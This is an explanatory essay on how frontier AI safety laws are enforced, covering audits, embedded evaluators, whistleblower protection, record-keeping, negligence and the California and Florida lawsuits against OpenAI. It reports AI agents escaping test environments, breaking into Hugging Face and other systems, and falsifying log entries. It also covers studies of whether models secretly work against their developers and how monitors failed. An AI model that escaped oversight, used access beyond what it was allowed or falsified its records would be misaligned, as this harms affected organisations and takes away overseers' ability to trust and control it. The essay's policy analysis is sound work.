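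Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor must check whether the company's framework covers the subjects the act lists, whether the company followed it, and whether the company's published reports match the unredacted originals. The act then requires a signed report on whether the company has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and a detailed assessment of internal controls.

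Suppose a framework promises that an employee will review every conversation flagged by the biology filter, and the filter flagged 50,000 last year. The auditor picks 300 of these at random and finds a record of review for each. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that employees missed fewer than about 1 per cent of the flagged conversations, which is strong evidence that the company kept its promise. But because the auditor sampled only flagged conversations, the company could pass the audit with a filter that misses half of the dangerous requests.

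Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" of this kind. They want auditors to choose their own measures and to judge a company against the best practice in its industry as well as its own policies. An Illinois auditor could do some of this when assessing internal controls, but the act only requires an audit of compliance.

Even a diligent auditor may not be able to tell whether the company is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves:

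| Level | What the auditor can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice |
| 2 | Conclusions about the company as a whole, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Conclusions that take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
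| 4 | A conclusion that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Illinois's act gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job but lets the company forbid note-taking and copying. The act does not set a level, though these materials might be enough for level 2. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, shows how much an outsider can get by agreement. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that drew on confidential evidence. However, a reviewer with this access still has to trust much of what the company says.

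The auditor's independence is a separate problem. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that audits can be unreliable when companies hire their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the plants began to pollute less.

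Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers look urgently for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Illinois could fairly easily assign and pay auditors centrally, because its act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it.

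Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding expire when its stated assumptions stop being true. An annual audit in Illinois might cover none of the models on sale by the time anyone relies on it.

The state may not see the full report either. National Law Review (2026) describes full reports going to officials, but the act requires the company to send only a redacted copy. The company must keep the original while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General would have something to subpoena.

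### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have gone further than any of these laws requires by letting outsiders work in their offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, including Apollo Research, which will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

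The comparison below draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and, for OpenAI, on thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026):

| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much as for Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
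| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including their limitations |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a cut in public | Confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

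OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has less freedom than METR, because it needs the company's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, which is still under way.

This access mainly helps evaluators find problems nobody thought to ask about. METR's short investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found the falsified log entries that would matter most to a claim that the incident was reportable. Talking to employees also helps, because they can point out what an outsider has missed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like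 access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule lets OpenAI keep an inconvenient remark out of a report, but a formal confirmation might be more useful to a prosecutor than the remark. A false confirmation could break California's ban on misleading statements, and OpenAI could not dismiss it as one engineer's opinion.

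These arrangements all depend on contracts. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or decline to renew them, whereas OpenAI chose Apollo, whose first assessment lasts four months. These evaluators may well be more expert than anyone a state could hire, and their reports could give officials grounds for an investigation. But a law that relied on them would need to guarantee their access, especially after they had published damaging findings.

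### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell officials which document to ask for. In California, how much legal protection the employee has depends on their job and on what they report.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including a breach of the company's own framework. If a catastrophic risk involves no violation, the act protects only a "covered employee" who reports it, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who learned that the company had skipped a promised test could safely tell the Attorney General, but would have no clear protection for reporting that the model was dangerous even though the company had kept all its promises.

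To bring a retaliation claim under the act, an employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information showed a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, though the belief can turn out to be wrong. LawAI fears that people will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a danger is large enough to count as catastrophic. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees can use if they believe in good faith that something is wrong. If the company discovers who sent a report and fires them, good faith alone is not enough for a retaliation claim.

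Critics consider the coverage too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the definition of a covered employee and predicts that the act's qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment to the bill removed contractors from the protections. This is a serious gap because developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The act does not protect outside evaluators either, so METR's staff at Anthropic have only their contract to rely on.

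The criticism of the definition is weaker than the criticism about contractors. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety and might cover anyone who works on information security. But an employee deciding whether to call the Attorney General needs to know beforehand whether the definition covers them, and only a court can settle that.

New York dropped whistleblower protection from its AI bill, but the state's general law already protects contractors and covers reports of danger even when there is no violation. In Europe, contractors can use the AI Office's reporting tool to submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An anonymous source cannot easily testify, so officials would normally use the tip to write a precise information request.

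In California, once an employee who sues shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators shifted the burden because the company knows why it acted and has the personnel files. They could have applied the same reasoning to missing safety records.

### Records and presumptions

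Every method of collecting evidence works badly if the company has kept no records. California requires developers to keep only the unredacted originals of documents they redact, and Illinois adds only the audit report. Neither act expressly requires developers to keep the transcripts, settings and logs behind those documents, or specifies what a court should conclude if they are missing. The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to National Law Review.

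Ordinary court procedure gives developers only a weak reason to keep evidence. An American federal judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party should have kept them for a foreseeable lawsuit and meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that automatically deletes its test logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, would usually avoid this presumption.

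Employment law has a better model. Federal law requires employers to keep records of hours worked. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that when those records are inadequate, workers need only produce enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of the pay they are owed. The employer then has to disprove that estimate. Without this rule, the Court reasoned, an employer would benefit from failing to keep the records the law required.

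A frontier AI law could include a clause that a judge could apply without understanding the safety test, such as this hypothetical one: "A developer that reports the result of a safety test shall keep the prompts, outputs and settings for five years. If it cannot produce them, the court shall presume that the developer did not run the test as reported, unless the developer proves otherwise."

Storing test transcripts would cost little. A long test run of 2.5 million tokens takes up about 10 megabytes as plain text, so a million such runs would fill 10 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them for five years would cost about $12,000. Security is a better objection, because a complete set of transcripts from biological weapons tests would be valuable to a thief. The law could let companies keep the most dangerous transcripts offline.

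The presumption should also match what the missing record would have shown. Lost transcripts are a fair reason to doubt that a test took place, but a poor one for concluding that the model can help someone build a weapon. A court that drew that conclusion would be punishing bad record-keeping as severely as a catastrophe.

Finally, the records have to be genuine. Because log entries were falsified in the Hugging Face case, a developer should store logs where its models cannot write to them. To guard against later changes by people, it could also send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each log on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits a single character of that file. It would not reveal the log's contents, but an investigator could use it years later to check that the log had not been changed.

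The best source of evidence depends on what the enforcer has to prove:

| Claim | Best evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a test | An audit of the original logs, with a presumption against the company if they are missing | The test may have been a poor one |
| A safeguard was switched on | An audit of a random sample of system records | The safeguard may not stop a skilled attacker |
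| A safeguard works | Repeated attempts to defeat it by official testers or embedded evaluators | An attacker may find a method that they missed |
| A model lacks a dangerous capability | An official evaluation with full access and a large elicitation effort | A better-equipped tester might bring the capability out |
| The company knew of an incident and did not report it | A whistleblower's tip, followed by a binding request for the documents | Nobody inside may have noticed the incident |

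## Enforcing the duties in court

Even with good evidence, an enforcer has to show that the company broke a law, and often it has not broken any of the frontier AI acts. California's officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable, and SB 53 does not require a developer to test its models with reasonable care. When a statute does not cover the conduct or is weak, lawyers turn to older, more general law, and a judge has to decide what the company owed the public.

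### Negligence and the Hand formula

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their loss. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have saved the barge if he had been aboard to report the leak.

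In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody on board. He reasoned that an owner must take a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The developer has a duty to use it once the probability of the accident reaches 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of $1 billion is $10 million. If the safeguard would prevent only half of such accidents, the duty begins at 2 per cent. If the accident would do $10 trillion of damage, the duty to use a fully effective safeguard at the same cost would begin at one in a million.

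A judge can find out what the safeguard costs, and experts can at least argue about the size of the loss, but nobody can prove whether the probability of an accident is above or below 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below, a developer would need about 300 independent trials without an accident, or about 300 years if the figure is a yearly probability.

Hand acknowledged this weakness two years later in *Moisan v. Loftus*, where he wrote that attempts to put numbers on these quantities were illusory and that the formula was useful mainly for seeing which of them decided a case. The formula works well when one side of the comparison clearly outweighs the other. An example is *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand's earlier opinion about the tugs without radios. A radio set was cheap, gales on that coast were common, and the tugs lost two barges of coal, so he did not need a precise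 probability to find the owners at fault. He held that industry custom was no defence, because some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

That reasoning matters for AI because developers can often say that their rivals do the same. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could treat that practice as some evidence of what is reasonable and still find it inadequate, particularly if the missing precaution was as simple as disconnecting a cable.

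Negligence law has a gap for cyberattack victims who lose only money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a leaking gas storage facility sued for the income they lost when thousands of residents moved out. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company that loses a week's sales when an AI agent disables its supplier could lose a negligence suit for the same reason. A state attorney general, who represents the public rather than individual victims, can use other laws.

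### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. This is the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Meanwhile, the complaint alleges, it was assuring the public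 that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

The state says the attack was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody. The incidents the state describes include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 and attacks on software repositories.

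Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that traditionally covered things like blocked highways and foul smoke. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, surrender the profits of the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

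The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a nuisance, but not SB 53. In the introduction, the allegation closest to SB 53 is that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. That resembles a breach of the framework duty, but the state uses it there as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. The caption does not rule out the state also relying on SB 53, because a plaintiff can use a breach of almost any other law to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

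There are sensible reasons to base the main claim on the older laws, which avoid two arguments that a claim under SB 53 would face. The state's own emergency office had said in August that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, and OpenAI could dispute which of its documents the Act makes binding.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles the company out, and told the Associated Press that since the incident it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim in the suit.

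### What the state has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law gives the state three separate ways to win, and the nuisance claim gives it a fourth:

| Theory | What the state must prove | Where OpenAI can fight |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | The statements were accurate, or too general for anyone to rely on |
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law | That law requires knowledge or intent |
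| Unfair practice | In one common version of the test, the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct | The benefits of testing, and how little harm the incidents did |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares, which OpenAI's conduct helped to cause | Too few Californians suffered any interference |

The deception theory is probably the easiest to prove. The state has to compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, but it does not have to show that any particular customer believed the company or lost money. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. If the company had promised constant oversight of such tests, a judge could find the promise misleading without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. OpenAI might answer that paying customers do not choose a chatbot for the security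 of a research cluster, or that its statements described general aims.

The unlawful theory is harder to prove than it looks, because California's main computer crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Reporting on a separate lawsuit, Athrappully (2026) notes in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that a recent California law prevents a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But removing that defence does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. The state's evidence that the company ignored earlier signs of escape would therefore matter a good deal.

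The unfairness theory brings back something like Hand's formula, and the 80 incidents make the arithmetic easier. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring all the tests would have cost $40 million and prevented half of the incidents. The monitoring would have been worth its cost if the incidents caused more than $1 million of harm each on average. Investigators can try to establish the average harm from repair bills and lost data. A court can therefore get numbers from frequent small accidents that it lacks for a rare disaster, though these numbers reveal little about the disaster.

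The state argues in its nuisance claim that the damage careless testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs its value to society, according to IBTimes UK. California's courts have been fairly receptive to ambitious nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies over the promotion of lead paint for home interiors, because they or their predecessors had known of the danger. The companies later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states have been less receptive. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of a lawful product.

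That objection has less force against OpenAI. The state is complaining about something that escaped from OpenAI's premises, which is closer to the factory smoke of the old cases than to customers' use of a product they bought. The claim's weak point is the number of people affected. Reuters says the claim concerns disruption to local organisations and services, but Hugging Face is based in New York and some of the other targets were abroad. The state will have to show interference with a considerable number of Californians or persuade the judge that a continuing threat to them is enough.

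### How a company's warnings become evidence

AI developers have discussed the dangers of their own products more openly than most industries, which can help plaintiffs. Bonta points out that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, so the state can use a blog post or a safety report to show that OpenAI anticipated this kind of harm. That would make it hard for the company to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", but the law usually requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm.

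What a statement can prove depends partly on when it was made. A warning from 2024 is evidence of what OpenAI knew before the tests. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" only afterwards, so that description is weak evidence of what anyone should have expected in July, but it would be strong evidence against the company if something similar happened again. California's rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using repairs and improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The stronger safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August would therefore be poor evidence of carelessness in July, although a plaintiff could still use them to show that such safeguards were feasible if the company denied it.

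A warning about a danger is also different from an estimate of its probability. A developer that writes "we cannot rule out" some harm has shown that it considered the harm, but not that it put the chance above 1 per cent. In Hand's terms, the warning helps to establish that P is greater than zero. An internal document that estimated the probability would be far more damaging to the developer, so lawyers have a reason to advise engineers not to write such estimates down.

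SB 53 may matter more in court than its penalties suggest, because its reporting duties make large developers create evidence of what they foresaw, even if they say less in public. A victim could also argue that a breach of SB 53 is itself negligence, since California judges can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred. Courts have not yet tested whether that presumption extends to a promise the company wrote for itself.

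### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026, over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing safety warnings while marketing the product to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The case centres on consumer protection law, but PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and to hold Altman personally liable.

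Florida says the product hurt identifiable people, so it needs to argue about risk less than California does. Its difficulty is proving that a conversation with a chatbot caused what the user did next.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not sued. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against deceptive practices on much the same basis as California, and it can also act against unfair ones. Federal law defines a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

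The FTC has used its power over unfair and deceptive acts against companies with poor computer security. A federal appeals court approved this in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), after hackers had broken into a hotel chain's systems three times. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, even a very serious one. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

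All these cases rely heavily on what companies told the public, so a developer that promised little would be harder to sue. That is an odd result for safety law. The negligence and nuisance claims partly correct it because they do not depend on a promise.

### What the penalties would cost

The maximum penalties differ enormously. For a company with $50 billion of annual revenue, they work out as follows:

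| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | 0.000005% | Under 2 seconds |
| Florida's suit | $10,000 per violation | 0.00002% | About 6 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |

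The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of anything larger is more.

The amounts in the American rows depend on what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, California could recover $400,000 under the Unfair Competition Law, an amount this company would earn in about four minutes. But in deception cases, judges can instead count each communication or each person who received it. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. An appeals court upheld $302 million of the resulting $344 million.

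The smallest penalty in the table can become the largest if violations are counted that way. At $2,500 each, 600,000 misleading communications would match the European maximum of $1.5 billion, and ChatGPT has many more than 600,000 users in California. A court probably wouldn't simply multiply, because a judge would have to consider the seriousness of the misconduct and the company's wealth, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would limit the total. Even so, OpenAI's potential liability under the old statute is larger than the $2,500 figure suggests.

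SB 53 similarly leaves open how to count violations. If a company promises to run a filter and leaves it off for 30 days, the state could count one violation or 30. If it counts one, a $10 million safeguard costs ten times the maximum penalty for leaving it out. If the company also thinks it has only an even chance of getting caught, the state would have to count more than 20 violations for the safeguard to cost less than the expected penalty.

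Losing in court can cost this company revenue as well as penalties. It earns about $960 million a week, so an order that kept its main model off the market for two weeks would cost it more than the largest European fine.

### The case for relying on liability

Some scholars would rather have courts make developers pay for harm than have legislatures try to specify safe conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful.

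Strict liability spares courts from having to estimate the probability of an accident, which nobody can prove. In a negligence case over a $10 million safeguard that would have prevented a $1 billion accident, the judge has to decide whether the chance of the accident exceeded 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay the $1 billion if the accident happens, so it makes its own best estimate of the probability and buys the safeguard if that seems worthwhile. It can use everything it knows, including test results that it could not or would not show to a regulator.

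Strict liability also removes a serious gap in the law of causation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a $1 billion attack, and a $10 million safeguard would stop 40 per cent of such attacks. The safeguard prevents $20 million of expected harm, so the company should buy it. If it doesn't and the attack happens, a victim who sues for negligence must show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the attack, and 40 per cent is not enough. A company could omit every such safeguard and never pay damages. Under strict liability, the victim must connect the harm to the model, but not to a missing precaution.

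Connecting the harm to the model may still be difficult. An attacker might have used several companies' models and a library, then deleted the conversations. If the developer kept logs, they could settle the question, which is another reason to require good records.

A more basic problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could cause $10 trillion of damage. For society, a $10 million safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least one in a million. For the company's shareholders, who can lose only the $200 billion, it is worth buying only if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in 20,000. Between those two thresholds, even a perfectly enforced liability rule would give the company too little reason to buy it. Liability would not matter at all if the disaster destroyed the courts or killed most of the possible plaintiffs.

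Insurance may not solve this. Athrappully reports, from the nonprofits' complaint, that Anthropic said in a 10 November securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear operators share a pool of about $16 billion for accidents, which is large for a power station but small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

Weil anticipates the problem and proposes that when a developer causes a smaller accident, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. In a simplified example, a practice carries a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 billion a year. Because the smaller accidents happen about once every ten years, a court would have to charge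 $100 billion for each to make the developer bear that expected loss.

The idea is ingenious, but it still depends on a probability that no one can prove. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right sum would be $100 million, a thousandth as much. American law would also have to change. California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the victim's loss would satisfy the Constitution. That would limit the extra damages in the example to roughly $900 million. A legislature could authorise more, but the constitutional limit would probably remain a problem. The scheme also needs smaller accidents to happen first, and an engineered pandemic might occur without any.

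Liability therefore seems well suited to harms like the Hugging Face break-in, which are common enough to produce lawsuits and small enough for the developer to pay. It is a weak substitute for rules meant to prevent mass death, but it can be used alongside them. Weil presents liability as one part of a larger policy that includes compulsory insurance.

### Orders that stop risky conduct

A lawsuit for money usually begins after the damage, but a court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before any damage occurs. On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division for an injunction to stop them from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best current models. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending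 in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

To get an order before trial in a federal court, a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, that a mere possibility is not enough. State courts can be more flexible. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine. The site had not yet poisoned anyone, but the Illinois Supreme Court found that serious harm was highly probable and ordered the company to remove the waste. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought a court should be able to act on a smaller probability if the possible harm was very severe.

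Ryan's approach would suit AI better than a fixed requirement to show that harm is likely, and it matches how Judge Wright read "endanger" in the leaded petrol case. But it would also let a judge close an industry based on a frightening scenario. Judge Bright's compromise in *Reserve Mining* was to give the company time to clean up rather than shut the plant, which suggests that a cautious court would more readily order monitoring than a halt.

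California's rules favour public enforcers. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then weigh the two harms. An order to isolate test environments would be much easier to defend at that stage than a ban on training.

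Anyone who asks for an injunction must also say what it should require. A group of eight states has asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, but no judge could tell whether OpenAI had obeyed it. The nonprofits' request is more concrete, but the court would need a way to measure whether a new model was "more capable" than the last, and a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at hacking.

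In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down an FTC order as too vague to enforce. The order told a medical laboratory that had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. A judge could not punish the company for disobeying without first deciding what "reasonable" security was. California's lawyers will face the same objection if they ask for an order that OpenAI test its models "safely". They could avoid it by asking for terms that an inspector can check, such as no internet connection during hacking tests and a monitor that can stop a model within 35 seconds. OpenAI has already said it can do both, so it would be hard for the company to argue that they are impossible.

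Some defendants will argue that courts should not make such decisions. When a Hawaii resident sought a federal restraining order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI showed that it had proper safety measures, the company replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. This argument has some force against a request to halt a whole industry, because a judge hears only from the parties and cannot hire a staff of evaluators. It has much less force against a claim that one company misled its customers, because courts routinely decide such claims.

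The nonprofits face two further obstacles that the Attorney General does not. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court eased this rule in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, but the nonprofits will still have to prove that they did so. Unlike the state, a private plaintiff who wins an injunction before trial must also normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a month's freeze cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue a tenth of that month's revenue, the bond for that company alone would be over $400 million.
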